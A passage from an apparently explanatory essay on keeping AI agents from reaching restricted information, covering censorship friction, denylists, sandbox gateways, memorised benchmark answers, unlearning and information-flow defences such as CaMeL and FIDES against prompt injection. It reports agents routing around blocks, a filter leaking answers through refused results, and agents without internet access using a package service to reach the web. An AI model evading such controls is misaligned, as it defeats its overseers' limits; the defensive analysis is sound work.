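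Nearly half of the students who received the tool never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Fear of being watched doesn't seem to explain this, since most users visited pornographic sites with the tool even though they had been told that it recorded their activity.

The researchers also encouraged 650 of the students with the free tool to read foreign news. For four months they sent newsletters, followed by quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer found in the Chinese edition of the New York Times. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that average reading time on that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Students kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news paid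 to keep their access when the free subscription ended.

Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they would value the blocked sites. The filter worked partly because it kept people from learning what those sites offered.

The political scientist Margaret Roberts uses "friction" to mean censorship that makes information slower or more expensive to reach without forbidding it outright. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Roberts (2017) compares it to a tax. People with a strong interest in the information will put up with the delay or expense, while most others will settle for whatever is easier to find. Surveys found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents in China used a VPN. Among people who knew they could get round the filter but didn't, many said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble, and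 very few mentioned fear.

Friction stops working when people suddenly care about reaching what is blocked. Margaret Roberts calls this the "Achilles heel of friction" in APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, and she and a colleague believe that people downloaded millions of VPNs in response. Many then also began to use Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, which China had blocked long before.

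### Which of these results apply to an agent

In *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), Roberts argues that people can get past censorship only if they are aware of it, have a reason to look for the information, and have the resources to reach it. An agent differs from the Chinese public on all three, but not all of these differences make the operator's job harder.

Whether an agent knows that something is blocked depends largely on how the operator sets up the list. Only half of the internet users in a survey that Roberts describes knew that the Great Firewall existed. An agent may be equally unaware of a search filter that silently removes results. An error message such as "this domain is blocked" shows the agent that the page exists and that it would have to find the material elsewhere. With silent removal, though, the operator's own staff may not notice when the filter removes the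 wrong results.

The laboratory's agent differs from Chen and Yang's students because it has a reason to look for blocked information. The students had no particular need for foreign news, but the laboratory has told its agent to find a melting point, and no easier substitute would satisfy the task. An agent with an unrelated task is more like the students. If its job is to book a hotel, it has no reason to look for a blocked chemistry page, and even a short denylist may be enough to keep it from coming across one by accident.

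An agent can get around a block more easily than a person can in most ways. It doesn't get bored, reads Korean as easily as English, and has little to learn before it can use an unfamiliar site. Piracy blocking was effective because getting around it took people effort, and an agent would need much less. An agent that finds The Pirate Bay blocked would probably do what British users did in 2012 and go to the next site.

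But finding an unblocked copy still takes effort. When the courts blocked sites with links to films, people made fewer visits to the places where the films were stored. Similarly, if an agent depends on one search tool, a copy that never appears in the results is hard to reach even if its address is open. Agents also have limits on time, money and the number of steps. In the earlier example with 20 copies, cutting the agent from 300 searches to 10 reduced the chance of a leak from 62% to 9%, but it would also make the agent much worse at honest research.

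The experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that at least some of this friction affects agents. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell, so the agents didn't find all of the lost answers elsewhere. The experiment tested agents from 2025, and newer ones search more persistently.

How useful an incomplete denylist is also depends on whether its operator needs to reduce failures or prevent every one. A film company benefits from each viewer who gives up on piracy, even if others carry on. Evaluators also benefit from a partial reduction. If a denylist reduces the share of contaminated questions from 3% to 0.5%, the test score is nearly correct. An operator who wants to withhold the steps for making a pathogen more transmissible can't rely on a partial reduction, because one page that gets through may contain all of them. For that operator, the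 88% fall in visits to blocked piracy sites matters less than the behaviour of the most determined users. The heaviest users in the 2014 data made about 85 visits a month to the sites before the block and still made nearly 16 a month after it.

### What a sandbox operator can do that a censor can't

China's record isn't a fair forecast of what a laboratory could achieve, because a laboratory controls much more of the agent's surroundings.

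| | National censor | Operator of a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted traffic | Usually sees only the domain | Can decrypt it and read the full URL and the page |
| Place in the connection | China's filter watches from the side and tries to interrupt | A gateway can hold each request until it has checked it |
| Search | Doesn't control foreign search engines | Can choose the search engine or build its own index |
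| Records | Has to watch hundreds of millions of people | Can keep every query, page and command |
| Overblocking | Disrupts businesses and angers the public | Makes the agent worse at its task |
| Interest in blocked material | Usually low | As high as the task makes it |

The operator sets up the sandbox to trust the gateway's own security certificate, which lets the gateway decrypt each connection, check the request and the page, and encrypt them again before passing them on. The operator then no longer has to allow or block a site as a whole. The laboratory could block one folder on GitHub while leaving the rest open, and refuse any page that contains the wording of its answer key. Some programs reject connections decrypted this way, so the operator would have to exempt them or do without them.

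A gateway also has more time than the Great Firewall. China's lookup filter can't remove the real answer from the network, so its false answer has to arrive first. The laboratory's gateway can wait until it has finished checking, though this slows the agent.

Logs let the laboratory add any page that leaked part of the key to its list before the next run. China has no comparable record of everything its citizens have read, and people there can also tell others what they learn. In Chen and Yang's experiment, students were 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about a censored event correctly if their roommate had read about it on a foreign news site. A laboratory can keep information from carrying over between runs by starting each one without anything from the previous ones.

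The operator can also accept damage that a government would find embarrassing. When China blocked a delivery network's whole domain, it cut off a bank's website. If the laboratory blocks every archive, translation service and code-sharing site it can name, the only immediate loss is to its agent. The laboratory can measure that loss by giving the agent questions whose answers have never leaked, once with the full list and once without it. If the scores are about the same, the extra entries do little harm on that kind of question. If the scores are much lower with the full list, the test no longer measures how well the agent uses the web.

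Choosing the search index may help the most, because it affects both how many copies the agent can reach and what share of them the list covers. Suppose the web has 50 copies, but the laboratory's index contains only five and its fetch tool opens only pages in the search results. At 95% coverage, the chance that at least one copy stays open falls from 92% to 23%. If checking the text of each page raises coverage to 99%, that chance falls to 5%. But most operators rent their search from another company and can't tell how many copies its index contains.

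## What can an agent know without reaching any source?

Suppose the laboratory builds its own search index and removes every copy of its answer key, so that no search or download can return one. The agent may still answer "143 °C". The model may have been trained on the key before the laboratory wrote any rules, or the agent may work out the value from pages that the denylist allows.

### Answers that search agents already remember

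In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of search agents' success comes from memory. They gave six models the questions from four difficult tests without any tools, and counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. The models answered 38.9% of the questions on average, with results ranging from 20.4% to 62.0% depending on the model and the test. BrowseComp's questions are supposed to require long searches, but MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them from memory. On Humanity's Last Exam, restoring the tools raised the scores of three of the models by only 5.8 to 9 points.

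A right answer without tools doesn't prove that a model memorised the test, since it may have learned the underlying facts elsewhere. Four attempts at each question also leave more room for lucky guesses, so a model given only one attempt would answer fewer questions correctly.

The researchers then created the equivalent of a perfect denylist. They took a fixed collection of documents, with labels showing which ones supported the answer to each BrowseComp question, and removed all the supporting documents. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant documents and ones that looked relevant without supporting the answer.

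| Model | Answered without tools | Answered with search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of all six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with the censored search than with no search. Fan and colleagues think agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it. When nothing confirms a correct guess, the agent drops it and follows a misleading document instead. A long, fruitless search may also fill the model's context before it settles on an answer.

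An agent that scores low behind a denylist may still have the information. MiniMax M2.5 seemed to know very little when it had the censored search tool, but it answered more than five times as many questions when the researchers took the tool away. To find out whether the model remembers the melting point, the laboratory has to ask it without tools, and more than once.

The search logs fit this explanation. In more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a supporting document, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. An agent that half remembers a compound's melting point might search for the compound's name and "143 °C". Blocking the answer key removes one page that could confirm the number, but the agent had the number before it searched.

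### Questions too new to remember

Fan and colleagues also built a test from facts too recent for the models to have learned. Each of its 335 questions depends on information published in the 90 days before they assembled the test, such as details of a software flaw, a sports result or an earthquake. They left out famous events, because developers may soon add these to a model, and discarded any question that checkers could answer from older pages. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2%.

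With search, the 11 models the researchers tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new test, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but in their detailed results it ranges from 13.8 to 35.8 points, with nine of the models between 27 and 36. DeepSeek v3.2 scored lowest on BrowseComp but beat five of the other models on the new test.

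People with a search engine solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, so the new questions don't seem to be harder. Memory probably explains much of the gap. Some of the gap may come from copies of BrowseComp's answers on the web, since a new test's answers haven't had time to spread there. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also built a test on changing knowledge, because they consider fixed tests such as BrowseComp vulnerable to contamination.

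The laboratory could do the same by measuring a new compound and keeping the result private. No existing model could have learned the value in training, but the next generation might once the laboratory published it.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

An operator who can't remove a fact from a model might tell the model not to use it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tested such instructions on three models from 2024. In one task, they told a model to assume that today was a certain date, then asked for the exact date of a later event, such as the Costa Concordia cruise ship accident. They included only events whose dates the model had learned, and counted a leak whenever it gave the correct date. The table shows how often this happened when the assumed date was a week before the event.

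| Model | No warning | Told not to use later information | Asked afterwards to check its answer for later information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |

These questions are slightly unfair because they mention an event that supposedly hasn't happened yet, so they could reasonably be read as requests for the real date. But the models also leaked later information when the prompt didn't have this flaw. When asked to list notable research papers from before a cutoff, they often included later ones, and no wording of the instructions brought the leakage rate below 38%. The models may not have retained the month each paper came out, in which case they couldn't have followed even a clear instruction.

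Another task shows that a model can obey an instruction to ignore information without forgetting it. Liu and colleagues told models to pretend it was an earlier date, asked for a company's share price a year after that date, and counted a leak if the answer came within 3% of the real price. An instruction not to use later information cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 86.6% to 7.2%, but the average gap between its answers and human analysts' forecasts grew from about $72 to $491. GPT-4o seems to have avoided the real price by naming implausible ones, which a forecaster who had never seen the real price would not do.

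Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but the forecasting company FutureSearch doesn't rely on them. Its *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that a model can't forget on request, so the company tests its forecasting agents on events from after the model's training ended and lets them search only pages it saved beforehand. FutureSearch warns that a developer's later updates could still add newer facts to a model, although it hasn't seen this happen.

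### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A developer can try to keep a model from learning something by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter starts with a denylist of words instead of addresses. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. One version of the filter removed every flagged document. Another used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back.

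The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On questions where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general abilities didn't suffer noticeably. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology by training them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training much better than models with safeguards added after training.

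A document that looks harmless as a whole can still contain a few sentences on the forbidden subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens from the training data and left the rest of each document in place. They removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep the rest of biology.

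The largest model trained on filtered data had 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on unfiltered data could match its performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but even the largest was far smaller than the models companies sell as agents.

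Most operators use a model that someone else trained, so they can't filter its training data. Developers can instead try unlearning, which means training the model further so that it stops producing certain facts but keeps the rest of its knowledge. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but the facts often remain in the model. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of further training made the model produce them again.

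*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that supposedly unlearned facts could be recovered without giving the model new information, often more easily with multi-step questions. For example, a model that no longer names a person's birthplace might still name the capital of the country where that person was born. Unlearning seems to suppress direct recall of a fact but leave much of the related knowledge in place.

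### Giving the knowledge back

Even perfect removal only affects what the model remembers, as Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue, without experiments, in *UnUnlearning*. They imagine a model that has completely unlearned tigers but not cats or zebras. It still needs the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, so a user can restore the missing concept by explaining that a tiger is a big, striped cat. They conclude that developers would still have to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

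O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered models with 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The models did well when the summary was included with the question, which showed that they could use facts they lacked once they were given the text. The researchers point out that a person with a search engine could have found the same text, so a filtered model wouldn't help that person much. That offers little reassurance to an operator worried about what the agent itself might do with the knowledge.

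The researchers also tried circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a forbidden topic. The models then failed to answer questions on the topic even when given text containing the answer. Circuit breaking stopped working when the researchers both retrained the models on the topic and supplied the text, but an agent's operator can prevent that attack by not letting anyone retrain the model.

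Web tools can restore unlearned knowledge without a user's help. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a small model unlearn facts about public figures, then gave it tools such as web search. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's response, so lower scores mean better forgetting.

| Version of the model | Without tools | With tools |
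|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| After unlearning and training not to look the facts up | – | 47.5 |

Unlearning had only a moderate effect, and the tools more than reversed it. In a similar test on the contents of books, unlearning worked much better, reducing the score from 37.9 to 9.7, but tools raised it to 29.8.

For the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues trained the model in simulated environments with tools. They penalised it for revealing an unlearned fact and, less severely, for trying to look one up. They rewarded useful answers to other questions so that it wouldn't simply stop using its tools. This removed most of what the tools had restored, but the model's score on related facts it was supposed to keep also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

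An agent may also keep notes from earlier tasks. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting the original note doesn't remove the information if the agent has already summarised it or copied it into a searchable index. This is a problem for a company whose assistant is supposed to remember its customers, but not for a laboratory that starts every run afresh.

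Controls on memory and controls on access therefore depend on each other. Blocking example.org gains the laboratory little if the model learned the answer key in training. Even if the developer removed the key from the training data, an agent can still get it from a single open copy on the web. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a newer removal method, accordingly presents it as one layer of protection among several. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could combine the two kinds of control by keeping risky biology out of a model and giving only trusted users' agents access to a database that contains it. This works only if other users' agents can't find the same material elsewhere.

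### Working out a fact from permitted evidence

A model can also learn a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of the distance between a well-known city and a city identified only by a code name. One statement might say that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. None said that City 50337 was Paris, and the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away so that no single distance would reveal it. When asked which cities the code names stood for, the trained model was right 56% of the time.

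The researchers had similar success with other hidden patterns, such as the rule behind a series of number pairs, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. But they had designed the training data to point to a single answer, and the models became unreliable when the pattern was more complex. The researchers thought models at the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) covers models' related ability to use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

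An agent with the same distances in front of it has a much easier task. The distance to Sydney puts the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second city narrows this to at most two points, and a third distance normally shows which is right. GPT-3.5 failed at this when the researchers put the statements in its prompt, but they hadn't let it reason step by step. An agent that can reason in writing and run a short program could calculate the position in seconds, even if a denylist blocked every page naming the city.

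How well an agent can infer an answer depends on how much the permitted evidence narrows it down. Suppose an agent infers from related compounds that the laboratory's compound melts between 130 and 155 °C, with each of the 26 whole degrees equally likely. A single guess has a 1 in 26 chance of being exactly right, or about 4%. If the laboratory accepts answers within 5 °C, a guess of 143 °C is right for 11 of the 26 values, or about 42%. The agent could have that 42% chance without finding the key or any measurement of the compound.

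Dangerous knowledge is harder to judge. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a model with enough knowledge of general chemistry could derive a bomb recipe even if it had never seen one. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models kept their knowledge of general biology but did no better than chance on the harder version of the specialist questions, so they evidently couldn't derive those answers. But those models were small and had to answer without working through the problem first. A current agent with hours to reason might get much further, and these experiments don't show how far.

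Some facts can't be inferred because nothing else depends on them. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹², or about 3.2 × 10²¹, possible values, and no public page makes any of them more likely than the others. An agent that made a million guesses would have about a 3 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) chance of finding it. A password made from a pet's name and a birth year is much weaker, because both may be on its owner's social media page. Randomness only protects a password from inference, so the agent can still read a copy that someone has left in its files.

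## Can controls follow the information instead of the address?

A denylist entry for example.org does not block a copy of the answer key at another address. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked on information-flow control, which should still work after data is copied. It attaches a label to the data, passes the label on to anything made from that data, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. Several researchers have recently built it into AI agents.

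### Clearances, labels and flows

The early work was for governments and armed forces, which classify documents as confidential, secret or top secret. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer shared by people with different clearances. In their model, a program may open a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and it has every "need-to-know" category attached to the file. A program with top-secret clearance therefore can't open another project's files without the right categories. They proved that a system stays secure if it starts with only permitted accesses, adds only permitted ones and never changes the labels.

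They also pointed out that the rule could fail if a program added secret text to the end of an unclassified file. The file would still be labeled "unclassified", so someone without a clearance could read the secret. A denylist has the same weakness when someone pastes the answer key into a forum post, because the post has the forum's address.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) dealt with this by making the label travel with the data. Every file or variable belongs to a class, and a rule states which classes may flow into which others. When a program combines data from two classes, the result goes into their join, the lowest class at least as restricted as both. A report that draws on medical and financial records, for example, may go only to places cleared for both. The classes form a lattice, meaning that any two have exactly one join.

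Information can also move without being copied. In one of Denning's examples, a program sets b to 0 if a is 0, and otherwise leaves b alone. If b was 1 beforehand, its value afterwards reveals whether a was 0, even when a isn't 0 and the program never touches b. Denning called this an implicit flow. The CNN timeline similarly suggested, through what it left out, that there had been no war with Iran.

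### Why a denylist fails noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by its result, so that nobody has to trace every step. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. To check this, take any history of commands w, delete everything that the first group G did, and compare what a user u in the second group would see in each case:

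view of u after w = view of u after w without G's commands

This requirement must hold for every possible history and every user in the second group. If the first group creates a hidden file, the system must still return "no such file" when the second group looks for it.

In the laboratory's case, the first group is the staff who write the answer key, and the agent is the observer. In two possible worlds, the compound is the same but the staff wrote different values in the key. The laboratory has blocked example.org in the fetch tool but not in the search tool.

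| What the agent does | If the key says 143 °C | If the key says 151 °C | Same view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests example.org/answers | "This domain is blocked" | "This domain is blocked" | Yes |
| Searches for the compound | Snippet: "Q14: 143 °C" | Snippet: "Q14: 151 °C" | No |
| Opens a forum post that quotes the key | "They give 143" | "They give 151" | No |
| Opens a handbook with its own measurement | 143 °C | 143 °C | Yes |

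The denylist works in the first row, since the agent gets the same refusal whatever the page contains. But noninterference requires that the page's contents not affect what the agent sees in any row, and the snippet alone violates this.

The handbook passes even though it contains the right answer, because its authors measured the compound themselves and would have printed the same number without the key. The laboratory wants to keep out only what comes from the key, so noninterference describes its aim better than any list of addresses can.

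An operator who wants to withhold dangerous knowledge has to compare worlds in which the secret fact itself is different. Every source that reports the fact accurately would change with it, and so would count as a leak. Even then, the definition wouldn't cover everything the agent could learn, because Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left out cases in which someone infers a secret from information they are allowed to have.

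### Measuring a leak in bits

Noninterference treats a faint hint and a complete answer as equal failures. Information theory can tell them apart by measuring uncertainty in bits. If a secret S has possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(S) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The uncertainty that remains on average after the agent has made an observation O is H(S|O). The leakage is the difference, H(S) − H(S|O).

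Suppose the agent knows that the key contains one of four temperatures and considers them equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It then sees a garbled snippet that leaves it 85% sure of 143 °C, with 5% for each of the other three values. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.85 log₂ 0.85 + 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits

If every snippet the agent might have seen would leave it equally sure of one value, the leakage is 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits. The agent's chance of guessing correctly has risen from 25% to 85%, even though it hasn't opened the page.

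A leak's severity depends on how much uncertainty it leaves. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 71.5 bits of entropy. A page that showed the password's first six characters would leak about 35.7 bits, roughly 31 times as much as the snippet, but the agent would still have about 57 billion possibilities to try.

A low average can also hide serious leaks. If the agent finds the whole key in one run out of 100 and learns nothing in the others, the average leakage is only 0.02 bits. That is acceptable to an evaluator but not to an operator who is withholding dangerous knowledge.

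### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, are the best-known agent systems that use information-flow control. Their main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or e-mail to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two AI models and an ordinary program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of the system, explains how they work together:

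1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It never sees the documents that the agent will process.
2. A quarantined model reads those documents and extracts values from them. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, the ordinary program, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores each value with tags that record where the value came from and who may read it.
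4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in Alice's last e-mail, and an attacker has added text to that e-mail. The attacker can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model wrote the plan without seeing the e-mail. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to extract the wrong address. The tags would then show that the address came from untrusted text, and a policy could block the report from being sent there.

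This protection makes the agent less flexible, because the planner has to decide what to do before it knows what the tools will return. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Planning is much harder when the agent operates a whole computer, because the plan must cover the many things that could appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

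*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features that make a plan hard to analyse before it runs, such as jumping to a different part of the program when an error occurs. These features prevent strong guarantees about where information goes.

### How FIDES hides text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the planner adjust its plan as results come in. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

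When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the planner's whole context untrusted, and FIDES then blocks any consequential action, such as a bank transfer.

The planner can also get limited information about a variable without reading its contents. Suppose a user tells the agent to check three e-mails for a meeting request and add the meeting to a calendar. The planner has the quarantined model check for a request and restricts its output to "yes" or "no", so at most one bit of information from the e-mails reaches the planner, whatever an attacker wrote in them. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a new variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading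 it.

Costa and colleagues considered enforcing noninterference but judged it too restrictive, because it would have more or less prevented the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after it used one that might read secret data. FIDES enforces a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which stops direct copying but not implicit flows. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still learn something about the data it has read.

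The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks, and they paired each task with every attack from the same setting. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under the same rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

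| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The basic agent's average success rate across the four settings fell from 84% to 42% when the researchers turned on the checks, while FIDES reached 50%. Some of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks, for example, involve following instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

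A better model reduced the drop in completed tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and beat the basic agent by 16 points on average. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably reduce the drop further. The tested version didn't restrict the quarantined model to fixed answers such as "yes" and "no", so these results don't show how well the one-bit limit works in practice.

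### Newer versions from 2026

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES. Its planner receives the labels and the rules, so it can search for a plan that complies with them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label to trusted. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

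*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a way to endorse untrusted data without involving a person. A fixed program, with no AI model, compares an untrusted value with what the agent expects. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a value of their own choosing through it.

FIDES doesn't track implicit flows, but *SPA* (2026) covers many of them. If an agent takes a step only because of something in a secret document, the step inherits the document's label. SPA also checks labels before showing anything to the user. FIDES also erases its labels at the end of each run, so a note that an agent saves for later loses its history. *MemLineage* (2026) addresses this gap.

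Several agents can also work together under these rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested a version of CaMeL that protects messages between agents as well as each agent's own actions. Protecting the individual agents lowered task success considerably, but also protecting their messages generally lowered it only a little more.

### Why the open web is harder to label

CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text from steering an agent's actions and keep private data from reaching the wrong people. The laboratory instead wants to keep one piece of public text from informing the agent's answer.

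If an agent protected by FIDES found the answer key on a forum, FIDES would label the text untrusted and public, as Costa and colleagues do for anything from the open web. The untrusted label would stop the page from triggering a bank transfer, and the public label would let anyone read it, but neither would stop the agent from answering "143 °C". Hiding the page in a variable wouldn't help much either. The planner could put the variable in the final answer, and the laboratory would receive a copied answer even though the number had never entered the planner's context.

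The laboratory could add a third label, "derived from the answer key", and refuse any answer that carried it. The check that *SPA* makes before showing something to the user could enforce this. Attaching the label to the right pages would be difficult. For an e-mail, FIDES can use the sender and recipients as the list of permitted readers, but a web page doesn't come with a record of where its facts originated.

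*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, suggests that an agent could label web text by the site it came from. This would improve on a denylist in one respect, because the label would follow text from example.org into the agent's notes and summaries. But a copy of the key on a forum would get the forum's label, so the laboratory would miss it for the same reason that a denylist does.

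To be safe, the laboratory could label every page that might derive from the key. That includes any page published or edited after the key went online, so in practice the label would work like the date cutoff that Han and colleagues used, and it would also wrongly block some pages and wrongly allow others.

Cautious labels also spread, a problem researchers call label creep. In a system that only raises labels, a public dictionary becomes secret once somebody looks up a word in it while writing a secret report. A colleague with a lower clearance then can't use the dictionary.

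Labels spread further with AI models because the models mix everything in their context. When a model has read ten documents and writes one sentence, nobody can yet say reliably which documents influenced it, so the sentence has to carry the labels of all ten. Suppose an operator had a perfect label for "contains information from after the cutoff" and applied it to pages like those El Lahib and colleagues collected, about a third of which had such information. An agent that read five of these pages at random would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.67⁵) of reading at least one labelled page, and everything it wrote after reading one would carry the label.

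*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of how labels spread through teams of agents. Each task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data, and labels could not be removed. The simulation used only rules for how labels pass from one agent to another, without any AI models.

Labels spread least when every agent could send its results directly to the agent that needed them. When four of the 20 calls returned sensitive data, passing all messages through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the share of calls that ended up with the sensitive label. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. None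 of these designs stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues concluded that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

One way is to estimate which inputs a model actually used. In a test with a small agent, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, but in 3.9% of episodes it also dropped a label it should have kept. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. This would mean tracking leakage in bits, which the paper lists as an open research problem.

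### Filters that read each page first

If web pages come without labels, the operator can have a filter read each page and label it before the agent sees the text. The filter might look for fixed wording, as the fetch tool in *Search2Skill* did, or be another AI model, like the content filter Ma and colleagues used.

The laboratory first has to decide how much information to give the filter. A filter given only the wording of the questions will miss a forum post that gives the answer in different words. If the laboratory adds the answers, the filter can catch the post by blocking any page that gives 143 °C for this compound, but it would then also block the handbook, which the laboratory wanted to allow.

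A filter that checks pages for the answer can also reveal it. Suppose the agent has narrowed the melting point down to four values and searches for the compound with each of them. It gets pages for three values and none for the fourth, because the filter removed them. If all four searches would otherwise have returned pages, the agent can infer the correct value from the missing results, and the full 2 bits have leaked. Denning described a similar trick in 1976, in which a program deliberately causes security violations so that its owner can read a secret from the record of refused operations.

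To avoid this, the laboratory could refuse every page that gives a melting point for the compound, right or wrong. The refusals would then no longer depend on the answer in the key. But the agent would lose every legitimate source for this question, and the test would measure only whether it could work out the value.

Using an AI model as the filter adds another risk, since a page can contain text written to mislead the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that attackers can combine such tricks to get past both a model and its guard. It therefore recommends that a fixed program make the final decision. A fixed program can reliably enforce a rule such as "refuse pages with this label", but the laboratory would still need a model to judge whether a paragraph paraphrases an answer key.

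The filter also has to cover every route by which text reaches the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no general internet access used a shared service for downloading software packages to send arbitrary requests to the internet. That traffic would have bypassed a page filter inside the fetch tool.

### Two arguments that filters can't be complete

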